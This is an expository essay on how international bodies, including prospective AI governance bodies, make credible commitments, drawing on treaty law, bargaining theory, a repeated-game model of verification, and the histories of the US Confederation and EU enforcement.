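# Credible commitment by international AI governance bodies: authority, territorial limits and enforcement

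## What it means to speak for members and to bind them

Credible commitment is the problem of making a promise that others have reason to believe. A promise is credible when the promiser would be worse off breaking it than keeping it, or has made breaking it impossible. The problem gets harder when one body promises on behalf of many. An international AI governance body, such as a council of governments, an inspectorate or an association of companies, might announce that its members will limit the training of certain AI systems or admit inspectors, but the members would have to carry out those promises. Anyone relying on the announcement would want to know whether the members had agreed to it, and whether the body could do anything about a member that ignored it.

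Speaking for members and binding them are separate powers. Authority to speak is the recognised power to give consent or state a position on members' behalf. Power to bind is the power to make decisions that members must follow, including those that opposed them. An ambassador can speak for a government but cannot give orders to its ministries. A court's judgment binds the losing party, though the judges don't negotiate on anyone's behalf. The president of a trade association may announce a pledge that every member company approved and still be unable to stop one of them from dropping it later.

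States hand authority to international bodies in two main ways. Delegation gives a decision or a task to an independent body such as a court, secretariat or inspectorate. Pooling means deciding jointly by vote, so that no single member has a veto. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) treats the two as independent dimensions with different causes. States delegate to reduce the difficulty of working together, which increases as an organisation grows and takes on more subjects, while pooling depends on whether they will give up the national veto. Hooghe et al. (2017) measure both from an organisation's rules on who sits on each of its bodies, what each body may do, how it decides, how far its decisions bind member states and how the organisation handles disputes.

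An organisation can pool authority without delegating any, as a council does when it votes by majority and has no staff. It can also delegate without pooling, as when thirteen governments each keep a veto but set up a panel of independent judges. In *Soft Pooling*, Abbott and Biersteker (2024) criticise scholars for often conflating the two, and point to informal intergovernmental bodies whose members govern their collective decisions without delegating anything. The difference matters in practice for commitment, because a pooled decision rests on a majority that may be gone at the next vote, whereas a delegated decision can outlast the majority that set it up, provided the members keep funding and obeying the agent.

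### Who can commit a state

The rules on who may speak for a state are fairly exact. Most of them are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has been in force since January 1980 and has 119 parties on the United Nations list. According to its entry in LegaCarta, an International Trade Centre database, the Convention codifies customary law that already bound states. It covers only written agreements between states, so a joint pledge by companies, or a deal between a company and a government, has whatever legal force some other body of law gives it.

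Article 7 determines who can represent a state in making a treaty. Generally, a representative needs "full powers", a document in which the competent authority of a state names someone to negotiate a treaty or consent to it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need this document for any step. Ambassadors can adopt a text between their own state and the state that receives them without it, and delegates to a conference can do the same for the text that the conference produces. Adopting a text only means agreeing on its wording. If someone without authority purports to commit a state, the act has no legal effect under Article 8 unless the state later confirms it.

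Consent to be bound is a separate step, and a signature may or may not express it. Under Articles 11 to 14, the negotiating states can agree that signature is enough or that each state must also ratify. In ordinary political use, ratification is the domestic approval that turns a negotiator's signature into a binding obligation, but in the Convention it is the formal international act that follows that approval. Between signature and ratification, Article 18 obliges a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join.

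By default, the voting rules give majorities little power to bind other states. A conference adopts a text by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority picks another rule, but an outvoted state can still decline to join. Similarly, under Article 40, an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, unless the treaty provides otherwise. That exception makes pooling possible. A state can consent once, in advance, to a treaty's procedure for majority decisions, and later decisions can then bind it even if it voted against them.

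Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 requires every party to perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, no party may cite its own domestic law to justify a failure to perform, so a government whose parliament refuses to pass the necessary statute is still in breach. Under the exception in Article 46, a state can disown its consent if giving it broke a domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, but only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the violation was evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. If a negotiator accepts a clause that his government told him to reject, Article 47 binds the government anyway unless it had notified the other side of the restriction beforehand. States therefore bear most of the risk of their own internal mistakes, though a state can also disown its consent if the other side bribed or coerced its representative.

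Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty applies to the whole territory of each party unless the parties intended otherwise (Article 29), and it creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not consented (Article 34). The parties can impose a duty on such a state only if they intend to and it accepts the duty in writing. A treaty rule can still bind outsiders if it becomes customary international law, a slow process that nobody controls. Separate rules on jurisdiction limit when a government may apply its own laws to conduct abroad.

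A state may lawfully leave a treaty if the treaty's terms allow it or all the parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that no party may leave. A party can rebut this by showing that the parties meant to permit withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and must then give at least twelve months' notice. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. That would be hard to argue for a treaty about a fast-moving technology, because all the parties expect change.

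Finally, Article 60 lets parties suspend or terminate a treaty after a material breach. It defines this as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit, or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured one may terminate or suspend it. If there are more parties, all the others, acting unanimously, can suspend or terminate the treaty, either with the offender alone or altogether. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. And if the treaty is of a kind where one violation radically changes every party's position, any innocent party can suspend its own performance. An arms limit is the natural example, because a state that keeps disarming while another rearms puts itself at risk.

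All of these remedies allow the injured states to stop doing what they promised. None of them makes the offender pay anything or keep its own promises. Unless the treaty provides for something stronger, the only threat behind it is that it will end, and how much that deters the offender depends on how much it values the treaty.

### Why a legal duty is not yet a credible promise

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) shows that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, because doing so can make his promises credible. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because the seller knows he would. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000, and must forfeit $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000,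 which is more than he is willing to pay. His claim has become true, and if the seller can see the bet, she must accept his offer or lose the sale.

Schelling also saw that the seller can look for the third person and offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment is therefore weak if the person who can waive it is easy to reach and persuade. An international body's penalties have the same weakness if its members can vote to waive them and each member may need the same favour later.

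A promise commits a party in the other side's favour, whereas the house buyer commits himself against the seller. Schelling held that an agreement needs a promise whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. He cites the "right" of corporations to be sued, which sounds like a burden, but without it nobody would lend to them or sign a contract with them. Some parties have no equivalent. A kidnapper may want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner may gladly swear silence, but they may have no way to make the oath believable, which leaves both worse off. Where no promise will hold, the parties may have to change the situation itself. Schelling suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to destroy its usefulness.

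Sovereign rulers struggle to make believable promises to repay their debts, because they control the courts that would enforce them. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, studied how the English Crown overcame this problem. They argued that a ruler can become believable by building a record of responsible behaviour or by accepting constraints that leave no room for breaking the rules, but that a record is very seldom enough. The early Stuart kings borrowed under threat and repaid when it suited them. The forced loan of 1604–05, £111,891 nominally for one year, still had £20,363 outstanding in December 1609, and lenders who provided just under £100,000 in 1617 were not repaid until 1628. The kings also dismissed judges who ruled against them. They kept defaulting even though they knew that each default made the next loan harder to raise.

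North and Weingast explain this by how much a ruler values the future. Reputation restrains a ruler who expects to need credit again. A king who may lose a war, and his throne with it, cares far less about his credit in ten years' time, so reputation restrains him least when he is most tempted to break his promises. A new partner can also weaken the restraint. Edward I of England seized the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale and could lend to him instead.

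After the Revolution of 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan. Parliament alone could raise new taxes, and it gained the right to audit spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will, and they kept their posts during good behaviour. The settlement held without an outside enforcer because Parliament had removed two kings and might remove a third, and because it now voted enough revenue that the king had less reason to cheat. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

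North and Weingast conclude that lenders must have come to trust the government's word. That is plausible, but the Crown also needed much more money in those years because of a major war with France, and the rise in borrowing alone can't show how much was due to greater need and how much to lenders' greater willingness to lend. A second decision-maker also protects a promise only while it wants the promise kept. Parliament's veto helped creditors because Parliament represented people who held wealth and lent it.

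When many people share in a decision, a promise is hard to make as well as hard to break. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) examines this difficulty, describing negotiation as a game on two boards. At Level I, negotiators bargain with each other. At Level II, each takes the result home for ratification, which Putnam defines as any process, formal or informal, needed to endorse or carry out the deal. This includes a two-thirds vote in the US Senate and a trade union's decision whether to cooperate with an austerity programme. Ratification is not limited to democracies. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. A negotiator's "win-set" is the set of agreements that would pass at home, and a deal is possible only where both sides' win-sets overlap.

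Putnam therefore distinguished voluntary from involuntary defection, which most game theory had not done. Voluntary defection is cheating by someone who could have kept the agreement. Involuntary defection is failure to keep an agreement because the negotiator cannot get those at home to carry it out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing imports for customs, but Congress refused. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not keep a promise about textiles that he had made to President Nixon. A negotiator's good reputation does not protect against this kind of defection, since the negotiator may be sincere. The legal result depends on whether the state has ratified the treaty. If ratification is required and the legislature rejects the treaty, the state has not broken it, because it never consented. If the state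 ratifies and the legislature then blocks the implementing law, the state is in breach, and under Article 27 its good intentions are irrelevant.

The other side can find it hard to tell the two kinds of defection apart, and a negotiator has reason to blur them because a small win-set is useful in bargaining. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that sixty-seven senators would have to accept the treaty. Schelling had noticed that an executive gains the same advantage when its legislature limits what it can negotiate. If a negotiator pushes the tactic too far, however, the other side concludes that the negotiator cannot deliver any agreement.

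At the Bonn summit of 1978, Putnam's main case, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus of 1 per cent of national product, Japan promised to aim for 7 per cent growth, and President Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The deal did not provide for sequencing or protect against default, but Carter still kept his promise more than six months after Germany and Japan had enacted their parts. Putnam thinks the political cost of reneging had much to do with the deal holding, but he also found that a strong faction in each country already wanted the policy that the other countries were demanding. Bonn is therefore better evidence that promises can decide a close domestic dispute than that they can restrain a government set on doing something else.

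### A pact as a repeated game

A small model shows how these pieces fit together. Two parties have a pact, and in every round each chooses to keep it or break it. If both keep it, each gets 3. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that party gets 5 and the other gets less than 1, say 0. If there is only one round, each party gets more by breaking the pact, whatever the other does (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0), so both break it and get 1.

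Now let the rounds go on with no known end. Each party values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff today, with *d* between 0 and 1. This number reflects patience and also the chance that there will be a next round at all; North and Weingast's embattled king has a low one. Both parties follow a rule of permanent retaliation: keep the pact until the other breaks it, then break it for ever. Keeping it is worth

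3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

Breaking it brings 5 once and 1 in every round after that:

5 + d/(1 − d).

Keeping the pact is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. Cheating gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, so the pact holds if the later rounds together count at least as much as today.

That calculation assumes that the victim learns of the breach before the next round. If a breach instead takes *k* rounds to detect, the cheat collects 5 for *k* rounds and 1 from then on, which is worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d) in total. The pact holds only if this does not exceed 3/(1 − d), which requires d^k ≥ 0.5.

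| Rounds to detect a breach (k) | Lowest d at which the pact holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Two parties with a *d* of 0.8 will keep their pact if breaches come to light within three rounds, but not if detection takes four. They value the pact equally in both cases, and the retaliation is just as severe. The only difference is the speed of verification, the means by which others check whether a party is keeping the rules. In the model, the main effect of inspectors is to influence the decision whether to cheat, so faster inspection can sustain a pact between parties who trust each other less.

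The pact can also hold when inspectors are not certain to find a breach. If they have a chance *p* of catching it in each round, the pact holds when d ≥ 1/(1 + p). When *p* is one in four, the average wait is again four rounds, but the threshold is 0.80, a little lower than with a fixed delay of four rounds, because the cheat might be caught right away.

*k* includes both the time it takes to detect cheating and the time after that until the cheat's gains stop. Under the Vienna Convention's default procedure, a state that wants to suspend a treaty over a breach must notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If a party objects, another twelve months may pass before anyone can start conciliation. A treaty can set a faster procedure, and one meant to guard against rapid gains from cheating would need to.

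Verification also limits what parties can usefully promise. "Fulfillment is not always observable," Schelling wrote, and his examples include a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Nobody can tell whether it has. The parties then have to base the bargain on something observable, often with an arbitrary threshold, such as a stated rise in exports that counts as an adequate effort. They end up policing this substitute, which is rarely quite what they cared about.

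The model's assumptions favor the pact in several ways. Meeting the condition on *d* makes it possible to keep the pact, but mutual cheating remains just as stable. Permanent retaliation lowers the retaliator's payoff from 3 to 1, as it does the cheat's. Both would therefore gain from starting afresh after a breach, and a cheat who expects forgiveness has little to fear. False alarms are an even greater problem, because under this rule a single one ends a pact that both sides were keeping. The model also assumes that payoffs stay the same from round to round. If the payoff for breaking the pact alone were 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.75 with prompt detection and 0.93 with a four-round delay. If a few undetected rounds were enough to win the contest outright, leaving the victim unable to retaliate, no value of *d* would save the pact.

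Two earlier remedies have clear counterparts in the model. Schelling advised dividing a large exchange into small ones. If two donors will each give a million dollars on condition that the other does, neither wants to go first, but they can alternate small gifts and never risk more than one small gift at a time. In the model, this reduces what a party can gain by cheating before the other notices. North and Weingast's constraints change the payoffs. A penalty of 1, imposed in the round of the breach and actually paid, would lower the threshold for *d* from 0.5 to one third. The pact would then hold even for a party with a *d* of 0.4, which reputation alone could not restrain. North and Weingast insisted that such institutions complement reputation and do not replace it. Scholars dispute whether treaties in practice need penalties to work.

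### Four questions for any such body

A body that makes promises on behalf of its members adds a third level to Putnam's two-level game. Its officials bargain with outsiders, its members must then go along, and each member government depends on its own legislature, courts and ministries. A promise can fail at any of these levels, and an outsider who sees only the first cannot tell how reliable the other two are.

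Federations, trade courts, inspectorates and industry associations all faced this before anyone proposed one for AI. Six older cases have long records: the United States, the European Union, nuclear inspections, the World Trade Organization, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and company associations in nuclear power and chemicals. Three more come from AI itself, namely the joint pledges of its developers, the EU AI Act and a possible agreement between the United States and China. The same four questions apply to each:

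1. Who can consent for a member, and whose approval at home does that consent still need?
2. Can the body bind a member that disagrees, and did that member accept the procedure beforehand?
3. Where does the body's authority end, in territory, in subject matter and in the persons or companies it can reach?
4. What happens to a member that breaks its word or leaves: who finds out, how soon, and what does it lose?

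## The United States under the Articles of Confederation and since

Under their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, the thirteen American states had a Congress that could represent them but could not yet make them obey. The Articles took effect on 1 March 1781 and left common business to this single chamber, where each state had one vote. Article IX, in the University of Utah's *The Articles of Confederation (Abridged)*, gave Congress the sole right to decide on peace and war, exchange ambassadors and make treaties. Congress could also borrow money and issue requisitions, which required each state to supply a quota of soldiers or money. Treaties, loans and requisitions needed nine votes, and under Article XIII every state promised to abide by the result, so on paper Congress could bind a state that had voted no.

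In practice, Congress had no means of binding a state. It could not levy taxes, regulate trade or give orders to individual citizens, and its judicial powers hardly went beyond piracy, captured ships and disputes between states. In 1784 it asked the states for a limited power over commerce for fifteen years, but many did not comply, according to the Library of Congress essay in *Documents from the Continental Congress and the Constitutional Convention, 1774-1789*. The next year, a committee under James Monroe proposed a permanent commerce power, and few states replied.

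### Requisitions and the import duty

The states met roughly half of Congress's demands for money in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine Financial History (2017). Hardship explains part of the shortfall, since coin was scarce and families had lost labourers to the army. But the political scientist Keith Dougherty finds in *The History of State Compliance* (2000) that after the war the states were more able to raise money but less willing to hand it over.

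In 1785 Congress requisitioned $3 million from the states, four times the previous year's amount. Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays’s Rebellion, 1786–1787* attributes 30 per cent of it to foreign lenders who insisted on gold or silver. The requisition rose to $3,777,062 in 1786, and Congress declared it "obligatory on the States" (text in the online archive Documenting the American South). By then, some states had found a way to comply without sending much money. Pennsylvania and others gave their citizens state bonds in exchange for national ones, then deducted the interest on the national bonds from what they owed Congress (Financial History, 2015). This helped domestic creditors but not those in Paris and Amsterdam.

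The chapter "Collective Action and the Provision of Public Goods" in Dougherty's *Collective Action under the Articles of Confederation* (2000) explains why a state government would withhold money from Congress. If a state receives a tenth of the benefit of whatever Congress buys, each dollar it sends brings back ten cents' worth of defence, and it receives a tenth of the benefit of what the other states fund whether it pays or not. The state therefore had no incentive to contribute, even though the requisition obliged it to. In Dougherty's model, typically one state or none contributes.

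Congress considered both using force against the states and levying a tax of its own. In 1781 a committee that included James Madison proposed an amendment to let Congress use the army and navy against defaulting states (*Coercive Powers Amendment*, Journal of the American Revolution, 2015), but the states never adopted it.

On 3 February 1781 Congress asked for the power to collect a 5 per cent duty on imports, which required the consent of all thirteen legislatures. Rhode Island, with about 2 per cent of the population, refused in November 1782. Virginia then withdrew its consent, and by December the plan had failed (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties*, 2024). Congress tried again in April 1783. Some delegates thought the states would never let federal officers collect a tax inside their borders, while others feared that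 state collectors would divert the money whenever their own legislatures ran short. To meet the first objection, the new plan left collection to the states. New York still insisted on terms that Congress would not accept, and the second attempt also failed.

### One broken treaty

In the peace treaty with Britain, signed in September 1783, the United States made several promises that Congress could not keep by itself. Article 4 guaranteed that creditors on either side would meet no legal obstacle in recovering prewar debts, in full and in sterling. Article 6 ruled out further confiscations and prosecutions of people for the side they had taken, which mattered most to the loyalists, colonists who had supported the Crown. Congress needed the thirteen state legislatures to carry out both articles. Article 5 required only that Congress "earnestly recommend" the return of property the states had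 already seized, which it could do by writing to them. Britain promised in Article 7 to withdraw its garrisons "with all convenient speed" and not to carry off slaves or other American property.

The states soon broke the peace treaty's terms on debts. In March 1786 John Adams, the American minister in London, sent home a list of British merchants' grievances. Several states had barred interest on debts owed to British subjects. Virginia had let debtors clear their debts by paying the state treasury. New York's Trespass Act let owners sue people who had used their property behind British lines during the war. The merchants also complained that lawyers in Pennsylvania were afraid to take a British creditor's case.

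Britain meanwhile kept its forts at Detroit, Niagara and other points along the northern frontier, citing the unpaid debts. But it had other reasons to stay, because the forts protected a valuable fur trade and its alliances with Native American nations. On 8 April 1784, the day before the king ratified the treaty, London had ordered its governor in Quebec to hold the forts. Britain might have stayed even if every debtor had paid. The Americans could not find out, because they could not demand that Britain comply with the treaty while the state laws violated it.

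John Jay, who ran foreign affairs for Congress, reported on the dispute on 13 October 1786. After reviewing the state laws one by one, he sided with Britain on much of it. He advised that Adams should "candidly" admit that the states had violated Articles 4 and 6, while pressing a claim for the slaves whom British forces had taken away. Jay wrote to Adams on 1 November 1786 that not "a single Day" had passed since the treaty took effect without some state violating it.

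Congress did not act on Jay's report until 21 March 1787, when it resolved that state legislatures had no right to interpret or limit a national treaty and called on them to repeal every law that conflicted with this one. When Adams showed the resolutions to Lord Carmarthen, the British foreign secretary, Carmarthen said they did Congress "the highest honor", but the garrisons stayed. Adams did not receive authority to make a formal proposal until that summer, and he delivered it on 24 September, almost a year after the report. This was a nearly pure case of involuntary defection, since the people who had made the promise wanted to keep it and said so.

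As Jay's phrase "one or other of the States" suggests, the more states a union has, the more likely it is that at least one will break a treaty. If each of thirteen states independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping a treaty, the chance of all thirteen keeping it would be 0.9¹³, or about 25 per cent. For the union to be 90 per cent reliable, each state would have to be more than 99 per cent reliable. A foreign government that needs every member to comply will therefore trust the group's promise much less than a typical member's.

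### Hamilton's diagnosis

In *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, the fifteenth of the *Federalist* essays (December 1787), Alexander Hamilton traced the Confederation's failures to a single cause. Congress legislated for states "in their corporate or collective capacities" and not for the individuals in them. Hamilton argued that a law without a penalty for disobedience is only advice, and that a government can impose penalties through courts or armies. Courts can fine or imprison a person, but they cannot imprison a state, so a union that can command only its member governments must, in the last resort, either go to war with them or tolerate their disobedience.

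Hamilton also explained why he expected states to disobey. Shame restrains a group less than a person, because the members share the blame. State leaders would judge each measure by its effect on their own state, without the information Congress had. Once some states fell behind on their payments, the rest would ask why they should contribute more than their share. In his account, this was how partial payment had turned into near-total default.

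Hamilton thought a league of sovereign states could work for defined purposes if its treaty settled the details in advance and left "nothing to future discretion", though he added that Europe's powers had broken a series of such alliances almost as soon as they formed them. He objected to a body that kept making new decisions for its members but had no way to carry them out. His argument is weakest where he treats courts and armies as the only sources of pressure, because a union can also cut off a member's trade, as the new federal government soon threatened to do.

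### Did the Confederation do so badly?

In *In Defense of the Articles of Confederation and the Contribution Mechanism*, the economist Russell Sobel (1999) argues that Congress's revenue should be compared with what other tax collectors of the period, including the states, managed to collect, rather than with the imaginary standard critics have used. On that basis, he denies that collections were poor. He also prefers state contributions to direct federal taxation, because a state legislature that can refuse to pay acts as a check on federal spending.

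Dougherty conceded that the states contributed large sums, which is hard to explain with a theory in which one state pays or none does. In *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (2001), he replied that the contributions were still consistent with a badly designed system. Evidence on soldiers supports him. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) compared self-interest and duty to the union as explanations of why states filled their troop quotas. With one caveat, the pattern fitted self-interest, since states contributed when the Continental army was protecting them.

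Shays's Rebellion, an armed revolt by indebted farmers in Massachusetts, tested the system again in 1786. On 20 October, Congress voted to raise 1,340 more men from six states. Cain and Dougherty (1999) calculate in *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* that the states had the resources to fund a national army but withheld them. Massachusetts put down the revolt itself, with a force that Boston merchants largely paid for.

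Sobel may well be right about the revenue, but a collection rate of one half can be respectable for a tax and still useless as security for a loan, because the lender wants all the interest on time. Nor does collecting revenue help secure a treaty, which any of the thirteen legislatures could break by passing a statute at no expense to itself. The Confederation did best where it needed least from the states afterwards. It concluded a favourable peace, and it persuaded states to give up their claims to large areas of western land, which Congress could then govern and sell without asking them again.

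### The remedy of 1787

Madison had by then given up on armed coercion. He told the Constitutional Convention in May 1787 that using force against a state would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. The delegates chose Hamilton's alternative of governing individuals directly. Under the Constitution, Congress taxes people and goods directly and regulates foreign trade, and federal courts hear cases that arise under treaties. Article VI makes treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to apply them even when state law conflicts. It covers treaties already made as well as future ones, so it applied to the 1783 peace treaty with Britain.

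The delegates also bypassed the unanimity rule. The Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, but only among the ratifying states. Rhode Island did not ratify until 1790, after the Senate passed a bill to cut off the state's trade with the rest of the union. Its convention voted 34 to 32 for ratification within two weeks of the bill's passage in the Senate.

The Virginia debts show what had changed. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796) the Supreme Court held that the peace treaty overrode Virginia's law, so a debtor who had paid the state treasury still owed his British creditor. Enforcing the ruling did not require coercing Virginia, because the judgment was against a private person, whose property a marshal could seize. Britain left the forts in the same year, under a treaty Jay had negotiated in 1794, and the United States settled the remaining debts in 1802 for £600,000.

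Eleven states tried to leave the union in 1860 and 1861, and the federal government stopped them by war. Hamilton's reasoning implied that it would have to do so once whole states, rather than individuals in them, refused to obey. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Supreme Court held that no state may secede on its own authority.

### How the United States consents today

A treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. Thirty-four senators can therefore defeat a treaty the president has signed, and in 1999 the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did not get even a simple majority. Presidents mostly use executive agreements instead, which make up more than nine tenths of US international agreements since 1939 by the Congressional Research Service's count. These agreements rest on a statute that both houses passed by ordinary majority, an earlier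 treaty, or the president's own powers alone.

Under international law an executive agreement binds the United States as fully as a treaty does, but domestically an agreement that rests only on the president's powers cannot commit Congress to spend money or change a statute. Presidents also make political commitments with no legal force, such as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Putnam describes negotiators who hint that their legislature might reject a deal, but in this case forty-seven senators wrote to Iran's leaders themselves during the talks, saying that the next president could revoke such a deal. The next president did so in 2018.

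Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute. American courts then apply the statute, and the country is in breach abroad.

### Holding the states to a treaty

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920) is the high point of federal power over the states in treaty matters. Congress passed a law in 1913 to protect migratory birds, but two federal courts struck it down, holding that the Constitution gave Congress no power over the subject. The government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the statute. The Supreme Court ruled for Holland by seven votes to two. It held that because the treaty was valid, Congress could pass the laws needed to carry it out, including laws it might otherwise have had no power to pass. By the same reasoning, a treaty on AI and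 a statute implementing it could displace state AI laws.

A treaty cannot take away constitutional rights, as the Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had used the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who spread chemicals on the door handle and mailbox of a friend who had become pregnant by the woman's husband. The Court read the statute narrowly and threw out the conviction, because it would not assume that Congress had meant the statute to cover ordinary local crime. It did not overrule *Holland*, though three justices wanted to limit the treaty power.

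An international ruling can go unenforced in the United States when Congress does not act. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. Mexico took his case and others to the International Court of Justice, which in 2004 ordered the United States to have its courts reconsider the convictions and sentences of 51 Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

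In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. No one disputed that the World Court's judgment bound the United States internationally, but the majority held that the treaties behind it were not self-executing, meaning that American courts could not apply them as law without a statute. The UN Charter says that each member "undertakes to comply" with the World Court's decisions, which the majority read as a commitment to take future political action. The majority also held that the president could not turn such a treaty into domestic law by himself, because making law is the role of Congress. Congress could have passed a statute but did not, and Texas executed Medellín that August despite a further order from the World Court.

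The promise failed much as it had in 1786, because a state refused to comply even though the national government wanted to. In 2008, however, Congress had the power to make the state comply. A foreign government should therefore check whether Congress has written a US promise into domestic law, with penalties that a federal court can apply. Such a law makes the promise much safer when keeping it requires action by states or companies.

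### Leaving

The Constitution has no rule on who may take the country out of a treaty. When President Carter gave notice in 1978 that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who was right, and later presidents have treated the power as theirs. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice. Donald Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. He left the Open Skies Treaty without giving Congress the 120 days' advance notice required by statute.

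The Senate had consented to all of these treaties. The need for a two-thirds vote makes a treaty harder to enter but has not made it harder to leave, so a partner that insists on a full treaty gains less security than the vote suggests. The Paris climate agreement, which President Obama joined without Senate consent, shows how little security an executive agreement can offer. The United States left it in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Domestic statutes are more durable. The Migratory Bird Treaty Act, which Missouri challenged, has been in force since 1918, and a president who withdrew from the underlying treaty would still need Congress to repeal the act.

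Congress has tried to limit the president's power to withdraw from treaties in one case, that of NATO. A law passed in December 2023 forbids the president to leave the alliance without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No president has yet defied it, and lawyers disagree about whether it is constitutional.

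## The European Union: court judgments, fines and deficit rules

The European Union has no army and depends on its members' courts and ministries to carry out its decisions, much as Congress once depended on the thirteen states. Its members still follow its trade and competition rules most of the time, and it has collected hundreds of millions of euros in fines from governments that refused to pay. The same governments promised each other to limit their budget deficits but have broken that promise many times, and none of them paid a fine for it in the first twenty-five years.

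The European Commission proposes EU laws and polices compliance with them. The Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, votes on the laws, usually together with the European Parliament. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in Luxembourg, interprets the laws.

Each state must ratify the Union's founding treaties and any change to them, and in doing so accepts in advance that the others can outvote it in the Council. Most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the states, representing 65 per cent of the population, though tax and foreign policy require unanimity. In September 2015 ministers voted to relocate 120,000 asylum seekers across the Union over the objections of the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. In April 2020, two and a half years after the scheme had expired, the Court ruled that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had broken the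 law by not taking part.

The Commission negotiates trade agreements for all the members, but if an agreement also covers matters that the states have kept for themselves, each state must ratify it. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, delayed the signing of one such agreement, the Union's trade deal with Canada. The Union can act only within the powers its treaties give it, but these allow it to fine companies as well as states. Under the AI Act, it can fine developers of AI models.

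### How European law came to bind

The founding treaties did not say that a private person could rely on them in court. The Court of Justice established this principle, which lawyers call direct effect, in *Van Gend en Loos* (1963). In 1960 the Dutch transport company Van Gend en Loos imported a chemical from West Germany. Dutch customs charged it a duty of 8 per cent, up from 3 per cent, although the treaty forbade members to raise duties against each other. Under ordinary international law, it would have been up to the West German government to raise this with the Dutch. The company went to a Dutch tribunal, which asked the Court whether an importer could invoke the treaty. Three governments argued that it could not, but the Court held that it could, because the prohibition was clear and unconditional.

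The following year Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who objected to the nationalisation of Italy's electricity industry, refused to pay his bill and argued that the nationalisation law broke the treaty. Italy replied that its judges had to apply the law because it was newer than the treaty. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964) the Court held that European law prevails over national law, whichever came first, a principle known as primacy. The American Constitution states the equivalent rule in Article VI, whereas the European judges inferred theirs from the purpose of the treaty. The governments have since acknowledged primacy only in a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007.

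These rulings take effect through national courts. Any national court can pause a case and ask the Court of Justice what European law requires, and a court of last resort generally must. The national court then applies the answer in its own judgment, so a government that wants to ignore it has to defy its own courts. Lower courts had a reason to cooperate, because asking the Court of Justice allowed them to set aside statutes that otherwise only a constitutional court could have struck down.

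Direct effect also helps to detect breaches. An importer who pays an illegal duty knows at once and has money to gain by suing, so the Union doesn't need an inspector in every customs house. But this depends on national judges who are free to rule against their government, and it works less well where a breach harms people who can't easily sue.

### From a warning letter to a fine

The Commission can also sue a member state under Articles 258 to 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It first sends a letter of formal notice, which usually gives the state two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and a deadline for ending it. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission may take it to court. Other member states can also bring such cases but seldom do.

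A first judgment obliges the state to comply but normally carries no penalty. If the state still does not comply, the Commission has to go back to the Court, which can then impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. The CJEU's *Asylum policy* (2024) mentions an exception that lets the Court impose a penalty in its first judgment when a state has not reported how it has written a directive into national law.

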